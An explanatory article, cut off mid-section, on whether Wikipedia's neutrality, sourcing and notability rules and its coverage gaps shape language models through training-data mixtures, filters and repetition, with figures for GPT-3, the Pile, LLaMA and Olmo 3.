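# Wikipedia in language model training data: do its editorial rules and gaps become the models' own?

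## Wikipedia's rules, model training, and the claim that links them

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and maintain in more than 300 languages. Its text is also commonly used to train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers have good reason to include it, since anyone may reuse its text, it covers a wide range of subjects, and its prose is fairly clean.

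Wikipedia's volunteer editors follow rules about which subjects may have an article, which publications count as support for a statement, and how much room each side of a disagreement gets. They also leave a lot out, partly because of these rules and partly because of who they are. The text is therefore not a random sample of what people write. A model trained on it might pick up the editors' habits and gaps along with the information, and if many developers train on it, their models might all end up with the same ones.

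### What the rules require

English Wikipedia's three core content policies are neutral point of view, verifiability, and no original research. Notability, the test for whether a subject may have its own article, is a guideline, which ranks slightly below a policy. According to Wikipedia's policy on policies and guidelines, editors should normally follow policies, while guidelines are best practices that allow occasional exceptions.

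Wikipedia's neutral point of view (NPOV) policy requires articles to represent the significant published views fairly, proportionately and without editorial bias. Each view gets space according to its prominence in reliable sources, not its popularity among the public or Wikipedia's editors. Editors call this principle due weight. For example, the article on the Earth does not directly mention the modern belief that the Earth is flat, although a separate article on that belief can discuss it at length. Where reputable sources contradict each other and are about equally prominent, the article should describe both positions.

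NPOV also governs wording. Editors should state uncontested facts plainly and attribute opinions to the people who hold them. For example, an article may not call John Doe the best baseball player, but it may report that a named commentator thinks so, or give Doe's batting average. Editors cannot agree to set NPOV aside on a particular page.

To apply due weight, editors need to know which sources to weigh, which Wikipedia's verifiability policy covers. A statement may go into an article only if a reliable source has already published it, even when the editor is certain that it is true. Whoever adds or restores material must cite a source that directly supports it. Reliable sources are publications with a reputation for checking facts. Peer-reviewed journals come first, especially in history, medicine and science, followed by university textbooks, books from respected publishers, mainstream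 magazines and reputable newspapers. Personal blogs, social media posts and other self-published material mostly do not qualify, with an exception for established experts, and neither does Wikipedia itself. English-language sources get preference on the English edition when they are at least as good and as relevant as foreign-language ones. Claims that contradict the prevailing view in a field need several high-quality sources.

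These two policies are connected because editors judge a view's prominence only among the publications they accept as reliable. When they decide which newspapers to accept, they also indirectly decide what a neutral article looks like. The sources themselves need not be neutral, but editors are expected to summarise the views in them in proportion to their prominence.

Wikipedia's no original research policy also prevents editors from introducing their own opinions by combining sources. If one source supports A and another supports B, an editor may not join them to suggest C unless a reliable source has already made that argument about the same topic. The policy page illustrates this with two sentences about the United Nations. The first says that the UN aims to keep the peace, but there have been 160 wars since its creation, implying that it has failed. The second changes "but" to "and"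 and puts "only" before the number, implying that the UN has done rather well. Both facts may have good sources, but the implied conclusion has none, and the policy bans such combinations because a small change in wording can so easily reverse the conclusion. Editors may do simple arithmetic, such as working out someone's age.

Notability applies before neutrality, when editors decide whether a subject should have an article. Wikipedia's notability guideline presumes that a subject merits one when independent, reliable sources have given it significant coverage, or when it meets the separate criteria that editors have written for fields such as film or academia. Coverage is significant when it is direct and detailed. A book-length history of IBM counts towards an article on IBM, but a newspaper's passing remark that Bill Clinton once played in a school jazz band called Three Blind Mice does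 not count towards an article on the band. Press releases, autobiographies and the subject's own website do not count because they are not independent.

The guideline determines whether a subject gets a page, not what the page contains, which is again a question of due weight. A subject that fails the test can still appear inside a broader article. The guideline also describes Wikipedia as a "lagging indicator", meaning that the outside world has to take notice of a subject first. A subject that journalists and scholars have ignored will usually have no article, however important it is to the people who live with it.

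### Who makes the rules, and who enforces them

The Wikimedia Foundation, a non-profit, operates Wikipedia but mostly does not set its editorial rules. It told Ofcom, the British communications regulator, that volunteers write the content and create and enforce the rules. The Foundation keeps certain legal rights and can impose a policy to prevent a legal or technical problem, but it rarely does.

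A new policy on the English edition starts as a proposal, which editors discuss in public for at least a week and sometimes for a couple of months. An experienced editor who took no part in the discussion then judges whether it reached consensus, rather than counting votes. Most new policies describe what experienced editors already do, so the people who make the rules are largely describing their own habits.

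Enforcement is also informal at the lowest level. Any editor can change another's text or object on the article's discussion page. Administrators, who are volunteers with extra powers, can block persistent offenders, and the Arbitration Committee handles disputes that could not be settled any other way. Discussions among ordinary editors can also lead to bans. In June 2026, one ended in an indefinite ban for Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger over allegations of improper campaigning, which he denies, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’*.

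All of this describes English Wikipedia, and "Wikipedia's rules" here means the rules of that edition, which matters most for models that work mainly in English. Other language editions have their own rules, and some have no neutrality policy. In June the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) announced that a proposed baseline standard for those editions was open for discussion until July 15.

A rule also does not guarantee that the text follows it. When editors think that an article breaks NPOV and cannot fix it at once, they put a banner on it. Diff's *A dated benchmark of NPOV disputes on English Wikipedia* (2026), a post on the Wikimedia movement's blog, describes a collection of roughly 2,000 such disputes. The researchers traced each banner to the revision that introduced it, and paired each article with a similar, equally busy one that had never carried a banner. A year before the banner went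 up, the disputed articles already read as more subjective than their partners, and the gap stayed flat over that year. The researchers had expected the articles to become less neutral in the months before the banner. A separate measure of one-sidedness, which ignored tone, showed the same pattern. Only some vocabulary typical of disputes gradually became more common beforehand.

The banner records an editor's complaint, which doesn't prove bias. Still, a developer who downloads Wikipedia on a given day gets many articles that have no banner but already contain the qualities editors will dispute next year. A model trained on that download learns from the articles, which only approximate the policy.

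### How a model learns from text

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, software runs the model on a very large body of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make those tokens a little more probable. After enough text, the model can continue almost any passage plausibly, because good predictions depend heavily on grammar, facts and style.

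Many recent models then go through midtraining, a shorter stage of the same kind that uses a smaller, more selective body of text. The model at this stage is called a base model. It continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on example answers, or reward it for answers that people or other models prefer, which lets them shape its tone, caution and handling of controversial questions quite directly.

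Developers assemble the text for pretraining from many sources: web pages, books, computer code, scientific papers, Wikipedia. The list of sources, with the share of tokens from each, is the mixture. Shares matter because of what the training software tries to reduce, which is the model's average prediction error, or loss. Leaving out refinements, the average over the whole mixture is

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

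where L₁ is the average loss on the first source, w₁ is that source's share of the tokens, and so on. The shares add up to 1. A source with a share of 3% contributes three times as much to this sum, for the same loss per token, as a source with a share of 1%.

A developer can change a source's share of the training data without finding new text, by training on some sources more times than others. One complete reading of a source during training is called a pass, or epoch. Upweighting a source means giving it a larger share than its size alone would. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Wikipedia has 10 billion tokens and everything else in the collection has 990 billion.

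| Passes over Wikipedia | Passes over the rest | Wikipedia tokens read | All tokens read | Wikipedia's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 billion | 1,000 billion | 1.0% |
| 3 | 1 | 30 billion | 1,020 billion | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 billion | 104 billion | 4.8% |

The second row shows upweighting as it is usually pictured, where training makes three passes over Wikipedia and Wikipedia's share nearly triples. In the last row, training covers only half of Wikipedia, once, but Wikipedia's share is the largest of the three because training skips nine-tenths of everything else. A claim that a model "saw a lot of Wikipedia" could therefore refer to the number of passes or to the share, and published mixtures differ on both.

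### The argument in five premises

The worry about shared outlooks and gaps runs together several claims that need different kinds of evidence. Written out, it looks like this:

1. Wikipedia counts for more in training than its size would give it.
2. The more weight a source has in training, the more influence it has on the finished model.
3. Wikipedia's rules, and the make-up of the group that applies them, leave regular features in its text.
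4. A model learns those features along with the facts.
5. The features survive post-training.

Therefore, models from different developers share those features.

Premise 1 is documented, at least for developers who publish their data mixtures. Premise 2 is about how training works, and it doesn't follow from the formula above. A larger weight in the loss pulls the model more strongly towards predicting Wikipedia's text well, but how far that changes its answers to a user's question about, say, immigration has to be measured. Premise 3 is about Wikipedia alone, and a researcher could establish or refute it without studying a model.

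Premise 4 is the main difficulty. Pretraining teaches a model to predict each kind of text in its own style, so a model can learn that encyclopedia articles attribute opinions and avoid verdicts while forum posts do the opposite, and produce either depending on the preceding text. The encyclopedic style counts as the model's own habit only if it appears when nobody has asked for an encyclopedia article. Premise 5 adds another difficulty, because post-training could remove habits learned in pretraining. It could also create a habit that looks the same, if a developer rewards balanced answers for reasons unrelated to Wikipedia.

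The conclusion is about several developers, so it also requires that the premises hold for each of them to roughly the same degree. If one company trains its model on Wikipedia five times over and another hardly uses it, a tendency that both models show probably has some other origin.

### Facts, coverage, evaluations and the rule

"Those features" covers at least four things, and the argument may work for some and fail for others. The first is factual claims. An imaginary article on a herbal remedy, for example, gives the plant's Latin name and the regions where it grows. Such claims are the least controversial thing a model could take from Wikipedia. They include errors, such as a wrong region that the model repeats from the article.

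Coverage is what Wikipedia writes about and how fully. This remedy has an article, while a similar one from another part of the world has none, perhaps because no independent publication has described it in detail. The article may have six paragraphs on clinical trials and one on traditional use. Wikipedia has a coverage gap where it treats a subject, group or region less fully than a stated baseline would suggest. The baseline needs stating because an encyclopedia that follows published sources will look complete compared with a library catalogue but patchy compared with a list of all the remedies people use. If the gap passes to a model, the model has a blind spot, which is something it regularly omits, does not know or gets wrong.

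Evaluations are the judgements a text conveys about its subjects. The article may state that there is no good evidence that the remedy works, or describe its promoters in a way that makes their standing clear. NPOV allows this because due weight favours the conclusions of the best sources. A model that adopted the evaluation would express the same scepticism even when a user only asked what the plant was. That scepticism would be part of the model's default outlook, the framing or stance it gives when the user has not asked for one.

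A much stronger claim than the one about evaluations is that a model learns the editorial rule itself. Such a model would handle a new dispute, on a subject Wikipedia has never covered, as a conscientious editor does, giving each view room in proportion to its standing in reliable sources. A model could repeat every verdict in Wikipedia's medical articles and still fail to do this for a new remedy. A model could also weigh views by their prominence in reliable sources but use a different standard for which sources are reliable, and it would then reach verdicts that no Wikipedia editor would accept.

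Wikipedia's policy pages are public and widely discussed on the web, so a model can learn to explain the due weight rule without following it in its own answers.

### Transmission and resemblance

Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot about a herbal remedy and gets an answer very close to the Wikipedia article in tone, content and verdict. This resemblance alone doesn't show that the model got its attitude from Wikipedia. Under Wikipedia's rules, articles summarise journals, textbooks and newspapers, so a model that was trained on the same sources could have reached the same view without Wikipedia. Alternatively, its developer may have rewarded caution about medical claims in post-training.

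Transmission is a causal link, meaning that if Wikipedia's text had differed in some respect, the model would differ in that respect too. For example, two models could have the same design, starting values and post-training, and the same other training text in the same order. One trains on Wikipedia as it is, and the other on a version whose editors followed a different rule, such as giving every published view equal space however few people hold it. That version has the same articles, of the same length, with the same undisputed facts, but its article on the remedy gives the enthusiasts as much space as the clinical trials.

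Now ask both models about the remedy. If the second one gives the enthusiasts noticeably more room, Wikipedia's treatment of the subject has passed into the model. If both are equally sceptical, then the scepticism comes from somewhere else, no matter how closely it matches the real article. (In practice one would want several copies of each model, because training runs that differ only by chance also give somewhat different answers.)

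The experiment can also separate the four things that might pass from Wikipedia to a model. Researchers can test facts by changing only the region where the plant grows, coverage by deleting the article or cutting its section on trials, and evaluations by reversing the verdict while keeping the facts and proportions the same. The editorial rule is harder to test, because a model might simply memorise the new treatment of each subject. To check for this, researchers can rewrite only half of the encyclopedia's disputes under the new rule, leave the other half out of both versions, and ask the models about the omitted disputes. If the second model gives equal room to all sides there as well, it has learned something general.

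Researchers more often run, or have the resources to run, an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one ingredient and compares the resulting models. Removing Wikipedia altogether is a valid ablation, but it cannot isolate the effect of the editorial rule because it also removes the facts, the careful prose and the coverage. Other text must then replace Wikipedia, or the model trains on less text. A difference between the two models would show that Wikipedia matters, but not which part of it caused the difference.

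The researcher would also need to replace the copies of Wikipedia on other websites. A large collection of web pages will contain many of these mirrors, which copy articles wholesale. Wikipedia's verifiability policy warns editors not to treat them, or publications that rely on Wikipedia, as independent sources. If the researcher rewrites only the official copy, the second model will still read much of the original encyclopedia, and the comparison will understate any effect.

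## How much Wikipedia models are trained on

Early language models were trained on a few small, curated collections, often including Wikipedia. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT and BERT as examples. When developers moved to web crawls, Wikipedia became a tiny fraction of the text they had, and for some years they compensated by training on it several times. The first premise, that Wikipedia counts for more in training than its size alone would suggest, rests on that practice. It holds for the best-known training mixtures of 2020 to 2023. For Olmo 3, a thoroughly documented 2025 model, it fails in pretraining. In midtraining, it holds only for questions and answers that another model wrote from Wikipedia passages.

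### Repeating Wikipedia, 2020 to 2023

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) lists the five sources of GPT-3's training data. The largest was 410 billion tokens of filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and the smallest was English Wikipedia, with 3 billion. Wikipedia was 0.6% of the combined text, but OpenAI made it 3% of the training mixture. Over a run of 300 billion tokens, training made 3.4 passes over Wikipedia and less than half a pass over the Common Crawl pages. OpenAI deliberately sampled more often from the sources it considered better, and accepted a little overfitting, where the model learns the repeated text somewhat too closely.

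WebText2 gained much more from this than Wikipedia did. Its 19 billion tokens of web pages made up 22% of the mixture and were used 2.9 times in training. It expanded WebText, which used Reddit upvotes as a sign that a linked page was worth including, as Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Pile*. GPT-3 was therefore trained on about seven tokens from WebText2 for every token from Wikipedia. Reddit users' votes are probably the place to start when tracing the model's outlook to the sources OpenAI favoured.

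Gao and colleagues assembled the Pile, an open collection of English text from 22 sources, and followed GPT-3 in giving the better sources more weight. One full run through the Pile includes three passes over Wikipedia, more than any other source gets. Even when counted three times, Wikipedia makes up 1.5% of the Pile, while PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, makes up 14.4%.

Wikipedia in 20 languages made up 4.5% of the training mixture for Meta's LLaMA (2023), according to *Data Mixture Inference* (2024). Training made about two and a half passes over the Wikipedia text, a figure that *Dolma* (2024), a paper on a later open dataset, rounds to two. Others then adopted LLaMA's recipe, much as they had GPT-3's. *RedPajama* (2024) describes an attempt to recreate LLaMA's training data from public sources.

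The table compares these mixtures with the two main stages of Olmo 3. "Share by size" is the share Wikipedia would have had if the developer had sampled every source at the same rate.

| Mixture | Year | Wikipedia text available | Share by size | Share in training | Passes | Wikipedia tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 billion tokens | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 | 9–10 billion |
| The Pile | 2021 | 6.38 GiB | 0.8% | 1.5% | 3.0 | about 6 billion |
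| LLaMA | 2023 | 83 GB, in 20 languages | 1.7% | 4.5% | 2.45 | about 60 billion |
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 2025 | 3.69 billion tokens, with Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.68 | 2.51 billion |
| Olmo 3, midtraining | 2025 | 4.22 billion tokens of questions and answers based on Wikipedia | 0.2% | 3.0% | 0.71 | 3.0 billion |

GPT-3's last column is a range because OpenAI rounded its figures. 3% of 300 billion tokens is 9 billion, but 3.4 passes over 3 billion tokens is about 10 billion. The token counts for the Pile and LLaMA are estimates based on file sizes and the Pile's average of 0.293 tokens per byte. LLaMA's estimate is the least certain because it includes text in other languages, which usually breaks into more tokens than English does.

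The developers of GPT-3 multiplied Wikipedia's share by about five, those of LLaMA by about two and a half, and those of the Pile by two. (What the extra passes do to a model is the subject of the next section.)

### Olmo 3 in pretraining

Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the training data and code for every stage along with the finished models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens, from which they drew a pretraining mixture of 5.93 trillion. They count Wikipedia together with Wikibooks, a sister site for free textbooks. The two had 3.69 billion tokens in the pool, and 2.51 billion of these went into the mixture:

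passes = 2.51 billion / 3.69 billion = 0.68

share = 2.51 billion / 5.93 trillion = 0.042%

Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up 0.040% of the pool. Training covered 68% of their text and 64% of the pool as a whole, so their share of the training data was almost exactly their share of the pool, and premise 1 is false for this stage.

The developers were willing to repeat data. Training made about three passes over computer code, 2.4 over scientific papers from arXiv and 4.5 over FineMath, a collection of web pages about mathematics. Code made up 6.9% of the mixture.

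The pool held 6.67 million documents from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, but only 4.24 million of them contributed at least one token to the mixture, so more than a third were left out entirely. The larger of the two Olmo 3 models was trained on slightly less than the full mixture because its run stopped at 5.5 trillion tokens. If Wikipedia was spread evenly through the data, that model's training made about 0.63 passes over the pool's Wikipedia text.

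The Wikipedia text also stopped at March 2023, when it was downloaded, while the web pages ran to the end of 2024. Edits made between those dates could reach Olmo 3 only through the web pages. The download covered the English edition and the Simple English one, a separate edition in plainer language. Ettinger and colleagues dropped every entry of 25 words or fewer, mainly to remove template pages.

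The developers did not give this source more weight because small sources, however valuable, might have no noticeable effect among trillions of tokens. They thought a source was worth considering for pretraining if it could supply enough tokens to affect the model's abilities at that scale, and that small sources were better reserved for midtraining. One full pass over 3.69 billion tokens would be 0.06% of the pretraining mixture but 3.7% of a 100-billion-token midtraining stage. The developers still kept Wikipedia in pretraining as a base source of encyclopedic knowledge.

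### Questions about Wikipedia in midtraining

The published mixture for Olmo 3's midtraining has no row for Wikipedia's articles, though that reasoning would suggest including them. It does have a dataset called Wiki To RCQA, where RCQA stands for reading comprehension question answering. Ettinger and colleagues collected passages from Wikipedia and prompted Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write questions and answers based on them. The developers adapted the constraints in the prompts from instructions given to people who write reading comprehension tests. This produced 22.3 million documents with 4.22 billion tokens. Midtraining used 3.0 billion of those tokens, which made up 3.0% of the stage's tokens, about half as much as it used of a similar dataset built from Reddit threads.

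Before including the dataset, the developers tested it in a short training run of 10 billion tokens, of which 4.2 billion came from Wiki To RCQA. Scores on a group of question-answering benchmarks were nearly two points higher than after a run of the same length on web pages alone. Most of the gain came on DROP, SQuAD and CoQA, which test whether a model can answer questions about a passage it is given. The dataset was meant to improve this kind of reading, and any knowledge of Wikipedia's subjects that the model gained was a side effect.

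This material makes up 0.2% of the midtraining pool but 3.0% of the data used in training, roughly a fifteenfold increase, although training never completed a full pass over it. But it is poorly suited to passing on Wikipedia's editorial habits. Questions that can be answered from one passage tend to ask for a name, a date or a quantity. Due weight is a property of a whole article, and it mostly disappears when the article is cut into passages. The questions also reflect Qwen's selection of topics. Facts could easily survive this process, but it's hard to see how an article's proportions would, though nobody seems to have tested that on this dataset.

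The previous version, OLMo 2, did use Wikipedia's own text in midtraining. *OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lists Wikipedia and Wikibooks among the sources for both that stage and pretraining. The researchers were building a test of whether one can tell from a finished model which texts it was trained on, so they needed text from each source that OLMo 2 had not been trained on. They found none for Wikipedia, which suggests that OLMo 2's developers had used the entire download.

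Researchers could therefore use the omissions from Olmo 3's training data to compare its answers about subjects whose Wikipedia articles were included with its answers about comparable subjects whose articles were left out. They would first need to check for copies of the missing articles elsewhere in the data.

### Share and absolute amount

Wikipedia's share of pretraining fell about seventyfold, from 3% for GPT-3 to 0.042% for Olmo 3. The number of Wikipedia tokens fell much less, to about a quarter, from 9 or 10 billion to 2.5 billion. Most of the drop in share comes from the size of Olmo 3's pretraining mixture, which is twenty times as large as GPT-3's. Including the midtraining questions, Olmo 3 was trained on 5.5 billion tokens taken or derived from Wikipedia, more than half the number of Wikipedia tokens used for GPT-3.

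Which of these comparisons matters depends on what the model is learning. Every source shapes a model's general writing style, so a source with a seventieth of the share has much less influence on it. For a fact about a small town in Moldova, the useful number is how often text about the town appears in training, because few texts in the mixture other than its Wikipedia article mention it. GPT-3 was trained on the average Wikipedia article 3.4 times, not counting anything outside Wikipedia.

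Wikipedia's overall share is also an average across subjects. Wikipedia can be 0.04% of all the text and still be most of what a model reads about an obscure nineteenth-century botanist, while its articles on American politics are a tiny fraction of what the model reads on that subject, alongside millions of news stories and forum posts. A low overall share is therefore better evidence against a broad, shared outlook than against shared blind spots on subjects that few people write about.

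Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text for *The Common Pile v0.1*, and trained two models called Comma on it, one with one trillion tokens and the other with two trillion. The collection includes the official downloads of the Wikimedia Foundation's English-language wikis and unofficial downloads of many other wikis. The licence requirement excludes most newspapers and most books still in copyright, and much of the book collection dates from before 1929. The collection does include some openly licensed news, along with government documents and transcripts of YouTube videos, but a model trained on it still has far fewer general accounts of recent history besides Wikipedia's, whatever Wikipedia's share of the tokens.

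### Mixtures chosen by search

Earlier developers set the weights by judgement. Ettinger and colleagues used an automatic search across all their pretraining sources, building on earlier methods such as RegMix. It works in three steps:

1. Train many very small models, with 30 million parameters and 3 billion tokens each, on different random mixtures scattered around the natural one, in which every source has its share by size. The rule of thumb was five small models for each source or topic in the search.
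2. Test all of them on a set of benchmark tasks and fit a regression for each task, which predicts a model's score from its mixture. The score is in bits per byte and measures how poorly the model predicts the text of the task, so lower is better.
3. Look for the mixture with the best predicted average score, while avoiding repeating any source more than about four to seven times.

Because the sources kept changing, the developers did this in rounds, freezing the proportions they had already found and searching only over what was new. The resulting mixture had a larger share of web pages about science and software and, as the pass counts above show, of code and mathematics, but Wikipedia's share stayed roughly the same. The limit on repetition can't explain this, because seven passes over Wikipedia and Wikibooks would have taken up less than half a percent of the mixture.

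Wikipedia's unchanged share may just reflect a lack of evidence about whether Wikipedia helps a model, because the method was poorly suited to measuring this. At a share of 0.04%, a small model's 3 billion training tokens include about 1.2 million from Wikipedia. (The early rounds used a different pool, so the number may have been somewhat higher.) An effect from so little text would be very hard to separate from noise, and a search that begins near the natural proportions then has little basis for moving away from them.

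The mixture also depends on the choice of benchmarks. When the developers optimised only for question answering, only for mathematics or only for code, the search produced a different mixture each time, and each mixture did best on its own target. The main search targeted all three areas. A developer who sets weights this way has no particular reason to notice if a source gives the model a certain outlook, because the model's score doesn't depend on how it treats a political dispute.

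### Copies in the web crawl

A table of a model's training mixture lists the official Wikipedia download separately from web pages, but the web pages can include the same articles, on mirror sites or in long quotations. Olmo 3's mixture has 4.51 trillion tokens of web text, about 1,800 times as many as it has from the official download. If just one web token in 1,800 came from a copied article, the web would supply as much Wikipedia text as the download.

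Developers do remove duplicates. Ettinger and colleagues started with 38.7 billion web documents and deleted exact copies, which left 12.8 billion. They then looked for near-copies, such as a document that appears on several sites with different headers and footers. A typical Wikipedia mirror fits this description. They kept the most recent document from each group of near-copies, which left 9.8 billion. Finally, they cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, leaving at least one occurrence of each.

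These steps remove most copies, but not all. They operated within the web pool, so a surviving mirror page would be in the mixture alongside the official article. The search for near-copies also ran separately on 32 portions of the pool, so two versions of an article in different portions could both survive. OpenAI's procedure for GPT-3 was stricter in one respect, because it also looked for near-duplicates across sources.

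The developers then scored the surviving web pages for quality. For each topic, they discarded the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. A mirror of a Wikipedia article might therefore appear seven times in the mixture or not at all. The average of 0.68 passes applies only to the official copy.

Researchers could measure how much this matters, because the data is public. Shi and colleagues used infini-gram, an index that finds any sequence of words in a huge body of text, to check candidate passages against everything OLMo 2 had trained on. Researchers could use the same tool to count how many times each article in a random sample from Wikipedia appears in Olmo 3's web pages. It would miss paraphrases, such as a journalist's summary of an article or a student's essay based on one.

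### Rewriting in Wikipedia's style

Some training text imitates Wikipedia without coming from it. Developers increasingly have a language model rephrase web pages before training on them. For one dataset, Nemotron-CC, developers rephrased two trillion tokens, according to Niklaus and colleagues. One of the dataset's five prompts was for a paraphrase in the formal English characteristic of Wikipedia. A page promoting a miracle diet would then read like an encyclopedia entry, though nobody has checked its claims against a reliable source or weighed them against other views.

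This makes it harder to draw conclusions from a model's tone. A model that writes like Wikipedia without being asked may have picked up the style from rewritten web pages, which sound like neutral articles but weren't held to Wikipedia's neutrality policy.

Rewriting web pages in the style of Wikipedia improves scores on standard benchmarks less than some alternatives do. Niklaus and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters from scratch on 21 billion tokens, half of it rewritten pages and half original ones, and averaged their scores over 12 tests. The Wikipedia-style prompt scored 13.14, compared with 11.82 for the original pages alone. DCLM, a well-filtered collection of ordinary web pages, scored 13.77 without any rewriting. Turning pages into questions and answers scored 14.58, and turning them into worked mathematics problems scored highest, at 15.31. Ettinger and colleagues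 kept only the questions and answers from the Nemotron rewrites for Olmo 3's midtraining and left out the rest, which had done worse than natural text. If other developers draw the same conclusion, encyclopedic paraphrase may fall out of use.

### Filters that treat Wikipedia as good text

Most of a web crawl is junk, so developers need an automatic way to find the text worth keeping. For several years, they used Wikipedia as the example of good text in their filters. Wikipedia can therefore influence the selection of far more text than it contributes to the training mixture itself.

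CCNet, a set of programs for cleaning Common Crawl, is the clearest case. As *RedPajama* explains, it scores each page with a small language model trained on Wikipedia, of a simple kind that predicts each word from the four before it. The score is the page's perplexity. For a page of N words, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th word,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N))

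If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 200, the perplexity is 200. Text that resembles Wikipedia is easier for this model to predict, so its perplexity is lower. CCNet then sorts pages by perplexity into a head, a middle and a tail, and a developer can drop the tail. *Dolma* describes the score as a measure of similarity to Wikipedia text.

A filter like this works on five words at a time, so it can favour formal phrasing and familiar subjects over slang, but it can't detect whether a page gives a minority view its proper space. It could plausibly pass on Wikipedia's register and some of its choice of subjects, but it is unlikely to pass on its rule of due weight.

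LLaMA's developers used CCNet and then added a filter more closely connected to Wikipedia's rules, a classifier trained to recognise pages that resemble the ones Wikipedia cites as references. Meta published few details about the classifier, so *RedPajama* rebuilt it. *RedPajama* extracted 38 million web addresses from a spring 2023 copy of English Wikipedia, downloaded 300,000 of the pages and used them as the classifier's examples of Wikipedia references.

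Wikipedia's editors had chosen those pages to support statements in articles. Their judgement about sources, which the verifiability policy governs, could therefore influence the Common Crawl part of LLaMA's training mixture. That part made up 67% of the mixture, about fifteen times Wikipedia's share. If the editors' preferences among publications reached any of these models on a large scale, they more likely did so through the Common Crawl data than through the articles themselves.

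The classifier was crude, however. The rebuilt version looks at which words a page contains and ignores their order. It has no data on a publisher's reputation for checking facts, which is the policy's criterion, and can only learn that cited pages tend to use the vocabulary of news reports and journal articles. It could therefore accept a press release written in that vocabulary and reject a careful account in colloquial English.

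GPT-3's developers also filtered Common Crawl by similarity to what they called high-quality reference corpora. They used the same term for the curated collections, including Wikipedia, that they added to the training mixture.

More recent filters use a different kind of text as their standard. DCLM trained its filter on OpenHermes-2.5, a set of instructions with answers mostly written by language models, and on ELI5, questions and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used both, added two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat, and took 30 GB of ordinary web text as negative examples. Another common filter, FineWeb-Edu, relies on ratings of educational value from Meta's Llama 3.

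In these recipes, the filter favors helpful explanations over encyclopedia entries. It still strongly affects what a model trains on, but Wikipedia's editors have no direct part in it. They may influence it indirectly, because the chatbots that wrote many of the example answers had probably trained on Wikipedia.

### What closed developers leave out

These figures come from developers who chose to publish them. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not release comparable tables for their current models, so outsiders don't know Wikipedia's share, the number of passes, how much rewritten text was used, or what standard of good writing the filters applied. Many developers who let anyone download their models disclose no more about their data. Ettinger and colleagues complain that research on reinforcement learning mostly starts from such models, whose pretraining and midtraining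 data are secret. Kandpal and colleagues point out that developers who train on unlicensed text take a legal risk if they share the dataset, and that copyright holders have already used takedown notices against the Pile.

Outsiders have tried to infer the training mixture from what companies do release, such as the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A common type builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text. The order of the merges shows which pairs were most common, which gives some indication of what the sample contained. *Data Mixture Inference* applied this method to LLaMA and estimated 6.7% Wikipedia, 23.1% books and 11.3% web pages. Meta had reported 4.5% Wikipedia, 4.5% books and 82% web pages for the model. The paper explains the difference by suggesting that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different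 sample from the model. If so, the method can't recover the model's mixture. The method reveals even less when a company borrows its tokenizer, as Meta largely did for Llama 3, adding 27,744 merges to the 100,000 in the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

The other approach is to test whether a model has seen a particular text, for instance by checking whether it predicts the text unusually well. Shi and colleagues tried 18 such methods on OLMo 2, where the right answers are known. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the best methods gave the higher score to the training text about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a perfect test of this kind would show only that a closed model had been trained on an article, not how many times or how large the whole training mixture was.

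## What extra repetition of a source does to a model

According to Premise 2, the more weight a source has in training, the more it influences the finished model. For facts, the increase is more sudden than gradual. A model learns almost nothing from a source whose facts come up too rarely, but it learns most of them once they come up slightly more often. How often each fact appears across all the training text matters more than the source's share of the mixture. Average scores on question-answering tests hardly changed when researchers took Wikipedia out of a training mixture or gave a model more of it.

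### Passes over the same text

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) is the usual reference on repetition. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained models of up to 9 billion parameters with different amounts of repeated text. Up to about four passes over the same text reduced prediction error almost as much as new text would have. Further passes helped less and less, and eventually not at all. GPT-3 was trained on 3.4 passes over Wikipedia, which by that standard wasn't wasteful.

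However, Muennighoff and colleagues repeated the whole training set rather than one favoured source, and they measured average error on held-out text. Their result helps a developer decide whether a fourth pass over the data is worth paying for, but it doesn't show what the model learns from the repeated text.

A model memorises more of a source's exact wording when the source is repeated in training. According to *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), Carlini and colleagues had earlier found that memorisation of training text rises with the logarithm of the number of repetitions. Going from one repetition to ten therefore adds about as much memorisation as going from ten to a hundred. But a model that can recite a sentence may still fail when asked about the same fact in other words.

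### A threshold for facts

Gu and colleagues tested whether models learn facts from a source that makes up only part of their training data. They invented hundreds of thousands of people and gave each one a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject of study and an employer. A short biography stated these facts in five sentences, with the wording and order changed each time it appeared. They then trained models on a mix of these biographies and ordinary web pages. They counted a fact as learned if the model could correctly finish a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

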